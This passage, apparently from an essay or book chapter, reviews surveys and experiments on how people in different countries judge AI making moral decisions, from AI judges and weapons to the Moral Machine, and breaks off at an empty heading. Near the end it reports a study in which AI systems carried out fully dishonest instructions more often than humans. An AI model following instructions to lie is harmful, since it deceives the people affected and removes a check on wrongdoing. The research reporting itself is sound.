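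The most useful comparison covers 20 countries from every inhabited continent. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed 500 people in each country, in samples that were representative by age and gender. (The article first appeared online in 2024.) They asked about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists, in three steps:

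1. For each job, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good holder of it should be.
2. They watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI, "at its full potential", could have each of the same eight traits.
3. They rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job, from 0 ("not at all afraid") to 100 ("extremely afraid").

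Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. Countries differed much less in how they ranked the jobs. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that respondents gave this order because readers can decide what to do with a news story, while a defendant has little choice about a verdict. That is plausible, but the survey didn't ask people for their reasons. They may instead have thought that a bad judge does more damage than a bad reporter.

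Fear of AI religious workers did not differ significantly from fear of AI journalists, even though religious traditions have some of the strictest rules about who may perform an act. People may reject a machine in a role without fearing it. For example, a Catholic who believes that a machine cannot absolve anyone may not fear a robot priest, because its absolution would do nothing. People can also fear something they would allow, such as surgery.

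Samples of 500 differ a little by chance, so Dong and colleagues checked whether the differences between countries were larger than that. They built 20 imaginary countries by drawing answers at random from the whole survey, regardless of country. The variance among the imaginary countries' averages ranged from 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the job. Among the real countries' averages, it ranged from 13.2 to 37.1, which corresponds to a typical difference of about four to six points from the overall average. The differences are therefore too large to be chance, but modest on a scale of 100.

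### Counting matches

Dong and colleagues propose that people fear AI in a job when they think it would lack the qualities the job needs. Their model turns this into a count. A trait is a match if the respondent thinks AI could have at least as much of it as the job requires, so each respondent has a score from 0 to 8 for each job. An invented respondent might rate judges like this:

| Trait | A good judge should be | AI could be | Match |
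|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 40 | 30 | No |
| Sincere | 85 | 50 | No |
| Tolerant | 70 | 60 | No |
| Fair | 95 | 80 | No |
| Competent | 90 | 95 | Yes |
| Determined | 60 | 75 | Yes |
| Intelligent | 85 | 98 | Yes |
| Imaginative | 30 | 45 | Yes |

This respondent has four matches. Across the whole survey, each additional match was associated with about one point less fear on a 100-point scale. Suppose a second respondent has the same standards for judges but thinks that AI could also be sincere, tolerant and fair enough. That makes seven matches, so the model predicts about three points less fear, for example 62 instead of 65.

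The count is also crude, because an AI that scored 94 for fairness would fail this respondent's standard of 95 and count the same as an AI that scored 10.

People's opinion of AI's potential did not by itself significantly predict how afraid they were. Their standards for the job mattered more, at least when Dong and colleagues compared averages for countries and jobs. It is therefore doubtful that better machines would automatically be less frightening. A highly capable AI judge, for example, might reassure some people and alarm others.

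### Why the model explains both 0.4% and 40%

The model explains 0.4% of the variance in fear among individuals. When Dong and colleagues instead analyzed 120 averages, one for each job in each country, it explained 40%. The 40% describes variation among those averages, not how much of a person's fear the model accounts for.

The difference comes mostly from averaging. If individual answers about one job typically differ from the average by 30 points, which is roughly what the variation among the imaginary countries implies, the variance among individuals is 30 squared, or 900. The variance between real countries was at most about 37, or 4% of that. Even a model that predicted every country's average perfectly would therefore explain only about 4% of the variance in individuals' fear of AI in that job. The other 96% is between people in the same country, who differ in their experiences, the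 news they read and their mood on the day.

Averaging over 500 people cancels out most of those personal differences, reducing the variance they add from 900 to 1.8 (900 divided by 500). The remaining variance is much smaller and comes mainly from differences between countries and between jobs. The model explains 40% of it.

The model is therefore of some use to a ministry that wants to know whether its citizens will fear AI doctors more than AI managers, but it is almost useless for predicting how a particular patient will feel. The relationship between the averages runs in the same direction among individuals, but it is very weak there. Assuming that a relationship between averages must also hold for individuals is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

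People everywhere fear AI more in some jobs than in others, which also accounts for part of the 40%. When Dong and colleagues allowed for this, the figure fell to 15%.

### Where the model fails

People fear AI judges substantially more than the model predicts. Something about judging other than the eight traits worries them, and Dong and colleagues say only that their model fails to capture it. One possible explanation is that a judge holds a public office, and none of the eight traits concerns who appointed the judge or whether anyone can remove them. Another is that a judge can send someone to prison. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a parliament could pass a law to answer the objection that nobody appointed the machine, but a law would not make people less afraid of prison.

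The model also fails in China, Japan and Turkey, the three countries with the lowest fear, where more matches were not associated with less fear. Dong and colleagues decline to build a theory on this, because they would expect a few exceptions among 20 countries by chance.

They also tested whether fear rose or fell with a country's religiosity, wealth, rule of law, investment in AI or tolerance of people who break social norms. They included the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores, which rate national cultures on qualities such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. None of these measures was significantly related to fear of AI in any of the six jobs. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, the result counts against the idea that devout or individualistic nations are bound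 to resist machines. Saudi Arabia and Turkey, both overwhelmingly Muslim, were near opposite ends of the range of fear.

Fear of AI is low in East Asia, but people and institutions there still reject some uses of it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to bring up children or provide personal care. In China, where fear of AI is among the lowest in the world, the top court forbids AI to replace a judge.

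### What makes a use acceptable

Asking people whether a use of AI is acceptable comes closer to measuring moral permission than asking whether they fear it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked about the acceptability of 100 uses, though only in the United States. Their 589 respondents matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each respondent saw 12 uses and ticked whichever of five descriptions applied to each: it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

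| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 62% | 64% |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| Giving spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 73% | 20% |
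| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 20% | 60% |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | 3.75 | 68% | 38% | 46% |

Nuclear launch was the least acceptable of all 100 uses, and thanking an AI assistant was the most acceptable, at 6.01. Respondents' reasons for objecting also varied by use. Few thought spiritual guidance from AI was risky, but nearly three-quarters called it unnatural. For asylum cases, they cited risk and accountability more often than unnaturalness. "Unnatural" is vague, but of the five reasons it is the closest to an objection to the act itself.

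Together, the five descriptions predicted 91% of the variance in average acceptability across the 100 uses. As with the fear survey, this figure applies to averages, not individuals. It may also be inflated, because people who dislike a use are likely to tick every bad description of it. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the figure fell to 47%.

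For uses by organisations, their formula predicts the rating from the share of respondents who ticked each description. It starts at 5.92, subtracts 1.64 times the share for "risky", 2.27 times that for "dishonest", 2.62 times that for "unnatural" and 0.99 times that for "reduces accountability", and adds 1.05 times that for "benefit". For criminal sentences the shares were, in the same order, 0.91, 0.39, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.20. These give a predicted rating of 1.83, compared with an actual rating of 1.85.

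The same formula gives a rough idea of how much of the objection concerns competence. If nobody thought AI sentencing was risky, the predicted rating would rise to about 3.3, still on the unacceptable side of neutral. If everybody also thought it was beneficial, the rating would reach about 4.2, just on the acceptable side. These predictions are only suggestive, because the formula compares different uses at one point in time and can't establish what would happen if one use became safer. Its estimate for benefit is also imprecise.

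Respondents could not tick anything like "it isn't the machine's place to decide". Some who held that objection may have ticked "unnatural" or "reduces accountability" instead. Others may have been able to express it only by giving a low rating.

### Control and connection

Some writers argue that Western people want to control machines and East Asians want to live alongside them. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found some support for this. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people online. Respondents rated how important it is for people to have control over what an AI does, and how important it is to have "a sense of connection" with it, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important").

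| Group | Importance of control | Importance of connection |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 4.21 | 2.61 |
| African Americans | 4.08 | 3.13 |
| Chinese | 3.72 | 3.81 |

The gap over connection is more than twice as large as the gap over control. Chinese respondents still rated control as important, and on average they wanted both control and connection. The two groups differed most over what an ideal AI would be like. When they had to choose between AI with autonomy and AI with little autonomy, 76% of Chinese respondents chose autonomy, compared with 28% of European Americans. Among Chinese respondents, 52% preferred AI that deals with people on its own terms.

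We can learn little from these answers about which decisions people think a human must make. Each respondent read about one imagined AI system that managed a home, a person's wellbeing, a team, a course of study, a factory or endangered wildlife. None of the systems sentenced anyone or chose whom to kill. Someone could be happy to let an AI control the heating as it sees fit and still want a human judge. The Chinese group was also younger and 70% male. Ge and colleagues still found the differences after adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but about a hundred people recruited online can't represent a country of 1.4 billion.

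### Polls on autonomous weapons

Polls on weapons come closer to a yes-or-no answer. In a 28-country Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in early 2021, 61% of respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half thought the weapons would be unaccountable. The campaign was seeking a ban, but the question's description of the weapons was fairly neutral.

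A newer survey found less resistance. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos question 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ipsos did the fieldwork from 28 January to 2 March 2026, nearly all of it before the war with Iran. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

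That last use was the least popular in all nine countries. But its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. The same respondents also said how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. In three of the countries the averages were:

| Country | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control | The automatic defence system is appropriate |
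|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |

Taken literally, these answers conflict, because most people strongly endorsed the principle and many of them then gave a middling or favourable rating to a machine that breaks it. Respondents may have pictured incoming drones or an invading army, since the second question mentions defence and an enemy. They may have thought that the officer who switched the system on was in control, which is the same ambiguity that has troubled the negotiators. Or they may have agreed with the principle because it sounds decent and agreeing required nothing of them. In the UK, 934 people answered the question about the principle but only 767 rated the weapon, so many felt unable to judge the concrete case.

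People who objected in principle tended to rate the automatic system lower, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted ratings about four times as strongly. Jungherr and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variance in support for military AI. Germans differ from one another far more than the average German differs from the average Chinese respondent. If this holds more widely, phrases such as "the Chinese view" or "the European view" describe small differences between large and divided groups.

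### AI in place of politicians

In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked about 2,800 people in 11 countries whether they would replace some members of their parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were against. Few respondents can have had a worked-out view on AI legislators, and some were probably expressing their opinion of their current legislators.

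The Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have more say over AI, held seven rounds of its online survey, the Global Dialogues, in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. According to the organisation's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives in government.

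The ninth round surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. About the same share as before, 36.6%, thought AI could decide better than elected representatives. But when the Collective Intelligence Project asked how they would most like decisions in their community to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf, and 8.4% chose another human deciding for them. The most popular answer, at 49.7%, was an AI that helped them understand the issues while they made the decision.

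Roughly ten times as many people thought AI would make better decisions than politicians as wanted it to decide for their community. The comparison isn't exact because the two questions concern different levels of government, but the gap is hard to explain if people care only about competence. The low figure for human substitutes suggests that many respondents object to losing their own say, whoever gains it. They weren't consistent, since a third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than sit through a longer meeting in person.

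One question in the same round came closest to testing whether people think some decisions should never be delegated. Told to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of respondents still said that it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with an explanation based on standing: humans are the ones affected, so "we are the ones who make the decision".

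The result has two weaknesses. People often answer a hypothetical question without accepting its premise, so some may have said "never" because they doubted that AI could ever be more accurate. It is also unclear what would make a criminal sentence accurate. A forecast of reoffending can turn out right or wrong, but people disagree about how much punishment a burglary deserves even when they know all the facts. A fuller survey would also ask whether the answer changes if voters or their parliament have properly authorised the machine. This would separate objections to the machine's lack of authority from objections to a machine passing sentence at all.

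Trust in AI also depends on the task. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults between 31 March and 2 April how much they trusted AI to "make ethical decisions". 23% said a great deal or a fair amount, and 36% said not at all. An American could have little trust in AI to make ethical decisions and still trust a chatbot more than a member of Congress.

### Who answers, and how they use the scale

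All of the recent surveys recruited people online. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that its ninth round was not nationally representative, since 67% of participants were under 35 and most lived in cities. The fear survey's national samples were representative by age and gender, but they also came from a commercial panel. People who fill in questionnaires for reward points are already fairly comfortable with computers. Village elders, monks and people without reliable internet are mostly missing from the surveys, although their communities have some of the most developed rules about who may decide.

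National surveys include almost no one from small peoples. In a country of 100 million, a self-governing people of 8,000 would supply, on average, one respondent in every 25 surveys of 500 people. Even if researchers sought out its members, averaging their private opinions would be a poor substitute for a decision their council had reached together. The 20-country survey included only two countries in sub-Saharan Africa, Nigeria and South Africa, so it offers little evidence about the traditions Wiredu described.

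People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Researchers have often found that Japanese respondents favour the middle of a scale, while people in some other countries use the ends more freely. Two people who are equally afraid may write 55 and 75, so the gap between Japan and India could partly reflect habits of answering. The ranking of jobs within each country is more reliable because the same people rated all six, which makes the result for judges the strongest in the survey.

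Jungherr and colleagues tested whether their questions worked the same way in each country and concluded that they could compare national averages only if they treated lethal and non-lethal uses separately. Translation also makes comparison harder, since the word for "afraid" may suggest dread in one language and mild worry in another. The wording can also push everyone's answers in one direction. Dong and colleagues concede that asking only about fear may have made people report more of it.

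People can also be wrong about what their neighbours think. When Dong and colleagues asked respondents how afraid most others in their country were, most guessed too high. In South Korea and Britain, offering some respondents a reward for accurate guesses made no significant difference. A community leader who reports that "our people would never accept this" may be overestimating their fear in the same way.

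Opinions also change. The video in the 20-country survey used Siri, self-driving cars and online advertisements as examples of AI, and respondents who now talk to a language model every day might rate AI's potential very differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed. Since people who see benefits in AI are more willing to let armies use it, resistance to autonomous weapons could weaken even if nobody changed their mind about the principle.

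## What experiments show about why people object

When people say in a survey that an AI should never sentence a criminal, they may mean that it would do the job badly, or that letting it decide would be wrong even if it did the job well. Experimenters can separate these objections by giving different groups the same story with one detail changed, such as whether a human or a machine decides, or how good the machine's record is. If the objection is weaker when the machine has a better record, at least part of it was about competence.

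### Drivers, parole boards, surgeons and drones

Much of the later work builds on studies that Bigman and Gray published in 2018 in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. They recruited people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, usually paying them 20 or 30 cents each. A typical study had about 240 participants, half of whom read about a human decision-maker and half about a computer. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for the human or computer to decide, that it should decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a permissibility score.

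In the medical story, a car has hit a child called Jason. He will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% risk of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents. In the military story, an officer or a computer fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
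| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Operation, and Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operation, and Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile misses the terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People rated the machine lower in every case. The computer that chose the successful operation even scored slightly below the doctor who chose the fatal one, though these ratings come from separate studies with slightly different wording. In a further study of 485 people, some read that the missile killed its target and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. This raised the ratings of both the officer and the computer, and the gap between them did not change significantly.

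People were therefore not just assuming that the machine would get it wrong. But one good result doesn't establish a good record, so a participant could reasonably have thought the computer was lucky.

### When a better record helps

Bigman and Gray tested the effect of a good record in two ways, both using Jason's operation. In the first, 201 people had to choose whether the doctor or the computer should decide. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer.

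Most people, then, did not think having a doctor decide was worth 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 decisions. The other 28% still wanted the doctor. Their answers suggest they thought the decision should stay with a person, although some may not have believed the computer's figures.

In the second test, each participant read about only one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. All participants learned that doctors average 75%, so they could have made the comparison themselves. This time the better record had no significant effect. The computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 and the doctor with a 75% success rate scored 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

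People in the second test could object to the machine without having to accept any extra failures. A health ministry might find that the public rejects AI for surgical decisions, then get the opposite answer by asking how many extra failures people would accept to avoid AI decisions. The two tests also measured different things. A parent might choose the computer as the lesser evil and still think the hospital should never have offered it.

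Bigman and Gray also gave 100 people a third option, in which the doctor decides after hearing the computer's recommendation. Sixty-four chose it, 32 wanted the doctor to decide without the computer's advice, and four wanted the computer to decide. The Global Dialogues survey later found a similar preference for AI that advises over AI that decides.

### How well the result has held up

The original drone study had a weakness because it described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the officer as having plenty. When Bigman and Gray reran the study without these descriptions, the officer still scored higher than the computer, 2.77 to 1.65, so the wording had not created the gap. They also cite experiments by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, in which people playing economic games preferred to delegate to a human rather than a machine.

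A more recent but looser test involved Americans who had had years to get used to chatbots. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 149 of them to imagine a clothing company that had not yet decided what counted as acceptable treatment of workers, and to say whether a human or an AI would define this more ethically. On a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), the average answer was 34.5. Bigman and Gray asked a different question, so this result can't establish whether the aversion has grown or shrunk, but it has evidently not disappeared.

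Bigman and Gray did not compare moral decisions with ordinary ones, such as which route a delivery van should take. They acknowledge that people might dislike machines making those decisions too. If so, part of what they measured would be a general distrust of machines that has little to do with morality.

### Whether the decider needs a mind

Bigman and Gray argue that people object because they think moral decisions require a full mind and machines lack one. They divide the mind into agency (the ability to think, plan and communicate) and experience (the ability to feel things such as pain, fear and happiness). In the parole study, people rated the human committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and 3.70 for experience, while they rated the computer 2.73 for agency and only 1.20 for experience.

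Bigman and Gray tested the explanation with a mediation analysis, which checked how much of the gap in permissibility remained between people who saw the same amount of mind in the decider. In the parole study, ratings of mind accounted for about 60% of the gap, mostly through agency. In the study of the failed missile strike, no significant gap remained after accounting for these ratings, and experience mattered more. When Jason recovered, only agency made a significant difference.

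These analyses can't establish that people objected because they saw less mind in the machine. Someone who already disliked the idea of a computer granting parole might have rated it lower on everything, including its ability to think. A better test is to change how much mind people see in the machine and check whether their objections change.

Bigman and Gray tried this by having 240 people listen to a recording of the computer that would decide on Jason's operation. In one version it spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, and in the other it sounded expressive and claimed to have them. The expressive version raised the rating for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but the permissibility score barely changed, from 2.29 to 2.43. Bigman and Gray suspect that people also found an emotional computer creepy, which cancelled out any benefit. Feelings may also matter less than they thought.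 Either way, the test was weak, because even the expressive computer scored below 2 out of 5 for experience.

A study of human decision-makers supports their explanation better. The officer in the missile story received a lower permissibility score when Bigman and Gray described him as having little capacity to feel (2.76, down from 3.24) or to think (2.71, down from 3.27). At least some of the objection to machines therefore seems to apply to people too, much as philosophers have objected to the sociopathic soldier.

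Better machines could ease doubts about whether a computer can think things through, since these are largely doubts about its competence. People who discuss their problems with a language model may already have fewer such doubts. But a machine would not meet the demand for feeling just by making better decisions. That demand is closer to Susienka's argument that a judge must be aware of what a sentence will mean for the person who receives it.

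### Occupations that people protect on principle

In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley, then both at Harvard Business School, asked Americans about the whole labour market. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 adults about 940 occupations. The procedure, which Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, describe in more detail, went as follows:

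1. Each respondent read standard descriptions of ten occupations drawn at random.
2. They said whether AI, with its current abilities, should help people do the core tasks of each job, and whether it should take those tasks over.
3. They answered again while imagining AI that outperformed humans at the job and cost much less.
4. They rated seven statements about whether using AI in the job was wrong in itself, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines".

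Automating the work had majority support in 30% of the occupations with AI as it was, and in 58% when respondents imagined the better and cheaper AI. People were willing to hand over jobs such as clerk, data entry keyer and transportation planner. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and will fade as AI improves.

The fourth step identified jobs that people protect on principle. Friis and Riley called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if its average score on the seven statements was above the scale's midpoint after allowing for sampling error. About 12% of occupations qualified. They include clergy, childcare workers and therapists, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that many involve caring for people, emotional work, public speaking or spiritual leadership.

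In the 20-country survey, religious work was among the jobs where people feared AI least, so the position of clergy here is further evidence that people can reject a machine in a role without fearing it.

Performance and principle don't explain the responses for every occupation. With the better AI, 58% of occupations had majority support for automation and 42% did not. At most 12 points of that 42% can be occupations that people found repugnant to automate. In the remaining 30% or more, about 280 occupations at least, most respondents opposed automation even by a superior machine, but their objections did not meet the test for a principled objection. Some respondents may have worried about unemployment or doubted that the machine would be superior. Others may have had moral objections that were too weak or too divided to meet the test.

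The figures for single occupations are also rough. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, so a "majority" for automating a job could be 13 people out of 25. With so few ratings, an occupation needed an average well above the midpoint before Friis and Riley could be confident that people found its automation repugnant. The true share of such occupations may therefore be somewhat higher than 12%.

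An occupation consists of many tasks, and people may want to reserve only some of them for humans. A congregation might be happy for software to plan the pastor's visits but not to sit with a dying member. In *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, 94–96% of respondents accepted AI as an aid to human work. Downes and colleagues found the same kind of division when they asked academics and communications professionals about their own work. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use AI for infographics but not for pictures of products for sale, which customers need to be able to trust.

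Some of the reasons these professionals gave were about AI's limitations, such as its lack of local knowledge, and others were about what it shouldn't do. The academic's reason was about the act itself, since a better lecture from a machine would be even less her own. The marketer's reason, honesty towards customers, is harder to classify.

### Do people mean it when they say never?

Friis and Riley relied on respondents to say that their objection would survive any improvement. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar result for AI in general. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who opposed it said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. The study concludes that these people start from a moral intuition and find arguments for it afterwards.

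That may be right, but people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, a 95% success rate did not make the computer more acceptable to participants until they had to choose between it and a less successful doctor. Some people who say "never" to an AI therapist might reconsider if the alternative were a nine-month waiting list. Others would not, and a survey that leaves out the consequences of refusing cannot distinguish the two groups.

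An objection also isn't irrational just because someone refuses to give it up. If they object to the act itself, how well the machine performs should not change their mind. The arguments people give are still worth examining, because an intuition about therapists, for example, might rest on a claim about confidentiality that engineers could settle.

### What the Moral Machine asked

The Moral Machine, the largest experiment on machine morality, was an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Users saw two possible outcomes at a time, such as the car killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing its three passengers, and clicked on the one they preferred. A full session had 13 accidents. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and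 territories.

The game varied nine things, including how many people would die, whether they were young or old, and whether they were crossing legally. Users' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's, so users choosing between the two spared the young one roughly three times in four.

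Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster includes Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The third consists largely of Latin American countries. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two.

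Players of the game chose which outcome they preferred, and had no way to answer that a machine should not be choosing. Someone who would ban self-driving cars could play all 13 rounds without that opinion appearing in the data, so the results don't show that millions of people around the world have agreed to let cars decide who dies. When Bigman and Gray did ask who should make life-and-death decisions on the road, people rated the human driver 4.33 and the computer 2.80. The clusters show only that countries differ in what they would want a car to do, not where people are more willing to delegate the decision.

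The game also gave players no option to treat everyone equally instead of favouring the young or the old. In a 2020 reply in *Nature*, the psychologists behind the 2018 studies reported that many people wanted cars to treat everyone equally when they could choose this. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had taken that position in 2017, when it rejected any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned officials to expect a backlash if a car sacrificed children, but they never suggested that governments had to obey the majority.

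The large number of decisions does not make the sample representative. As Inside Science pointed out, the users were volunteers with internet access, and nobody had selected them to represent their countries. Adding more volunteers reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias from sampling only people who choose to play an online game about car crashes.

### Blaming robots in Japan and the United States

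Bigman and Gray suggested that people in Japan, who might be more familiar with robots, could be more willing to let machines make moral decisions. In "Blaming the Reluctant Robot" (2021), Takanori Komatsu, Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz compared Japan and the United States, but asked about blame, not permission. Participants read about a human or a robot who could save several people by sacrificing one. Earlier experiments had found that Americans blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene. Komatsu and his colleagues found a similar pattern in Japan.

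This counts against the idea that Japanese people apply a wholly different morality to robots, but it doesn't show that they would let a robot decide. Blaming the robot for doing nothing implies that it should have acted, which seems to conflict with the view that machines shouldn't make such decisions. The two may be compatible if people don't want a machine put in that position but expect it to calculate correctly once it is there. People may sympathize with a person who freezes at the controls because they think the person hesitated to kill someone, but they are less likely to think that a robot hesitates for that reason.

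To compare countries' attitudes to delegation itself, researchers would have to give people in each country the same case, such as a custody dispute, with either a human or an AI judge. The gap between the ratings of the human and AI judges would then matter more than the ratings themselves. Comparing gaps would also reduce the problem that some populations use the ends of a scale more freely than others, since that habit affects both ratings.

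### Machines that check whether others follow the rules

Nyilasy and colleagues looked for a moral job in which people might prefer a machine, and chose compliance, which means making sure that others follow existing rules. In their first experiment, 259 people read about an athletic shoe maker that had appointed either an AI called Evalu8 or one of its executives to check that its factories met ethical standards. Those who read about the AI were slightly more interested in buying the shoes (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The AI also did better with Australian students asked about milk and T-shirts, and in a third experiment, about a bank, where the gap was wider (5.24 against 4.21).

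Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people thinking that the human was more likely to have selfish motives. The bank experiment supported this explanation, as participants rated the human 4.36 for ulterior motives and the AI 3.02. A more direct test in the fourth experiment did not support it. Some of the 601 participants learned that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit above ethical guidelines. If motives explained the AI's advantage, this news should have reduced it, but the advantage was about 0.3 points with or without the news. One complication is that people still suspected the AI of selfish motives less than they suspected the human.

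Participants in the early experiments also had reason to distrust the human. They learned that financial incentives could tempt the company to relax its standards, and in several of the experiments that its executives' pay depended on profits. That conflict of interest might lead anyone to prefer a machine. In the fifth experiment, the researchers replaced the executive with a person named Everett and asked participants directly whether he or the AI would produce more ethical results. For checking compliance, the average answer was 46.9 out of 100, slightly on Everett's side of the midpoint but too close to it to count as a preference for either.

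The contrary result therefore holds up only in part. People clearly minded AI less when it applied rules than when it made them, since the average for making them was 34.5. They were also more likely to mention that AI has no selfish motives when the job was applying rules (35%) than when it was making them (18%). People seem to prefer a machine to a human for checking compliance only when the human has a conflict of interest.

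This fits the distinction between making a decision and carrying it out. A machine that flags every factory employing children under 15 is applying somebody else's judgment, much as the Warumungu archive applies the community's rules about who may see a photograph. But actual compliance work usually requires judgment too. If a supplier's records are missing for March, someone has to decide whether to suspect fraud or bad filing. Friis and Riley's respondents may have had such cases in mind, because fraud examiner was among the occupations where they had strong moral objections to using a capable AI.

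### What delegation does to the person delegating

A machine's lack of selfish motives does not help much if the person instructing it has them. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues used tasks in which people could earn more money by lying, such as reporting the result of a die roll. People were more dishonest when they delegated the task to AI than when they did it themselves, according to the summary in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025).

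People cheated much less when they had to write explicit rules for the AI than when they could set a general goal or choose its training data. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly avoid knowing that this is a lie, whereas telling the program to favour profit over accuracy lets a person leave the details to it and feel less responsible for them. Köbis and colleagues also found that AI systems carried out fully dishonest instructions more often than human agents did.

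This is evidence for an objection to delegation that applies even when the software does exactly what its user wants. Delegating can cause harm by making the user willing to want worse things. The other experiments can't detect this effect, since their participants judged other people's decisions to delegate. Susienka worries that citizens who hand over hard judgments will stop feeling responsible for them. Cheating over a die for a few minutes is a much smaller matter, but it shows that the feeling of responsibility can weaken quickly.

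The rabbis held that a person could not act as another's agent for a transgression, partly because the agent was free to refuse. A human assistant told to falsify the accounts may object, and expecting that objection probably deters some employers from asking. Software that refused such instructions would restore part of the deterrent. So would requiring people to give the software an explicit rule. For example, a council that uses software to detect benefit fraud could have officials write down what counts as suspicious, instead of telling the program to maximise the money recovered.

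Other people may not accept the machine as an excuse. Leib and colleagues let participants give up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly, some of whom had first read advice from an AI or a human. Compared with wrongdoers who had received no advice, participants punished those who had received selfish advice less and those who had ignored generous advice more. They punished wrongdoers equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although they held them more responsible after AI advice. An official who blames the software may therefore get some leniency, but no more than one who blames a colleague.

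### What experiments cannot show

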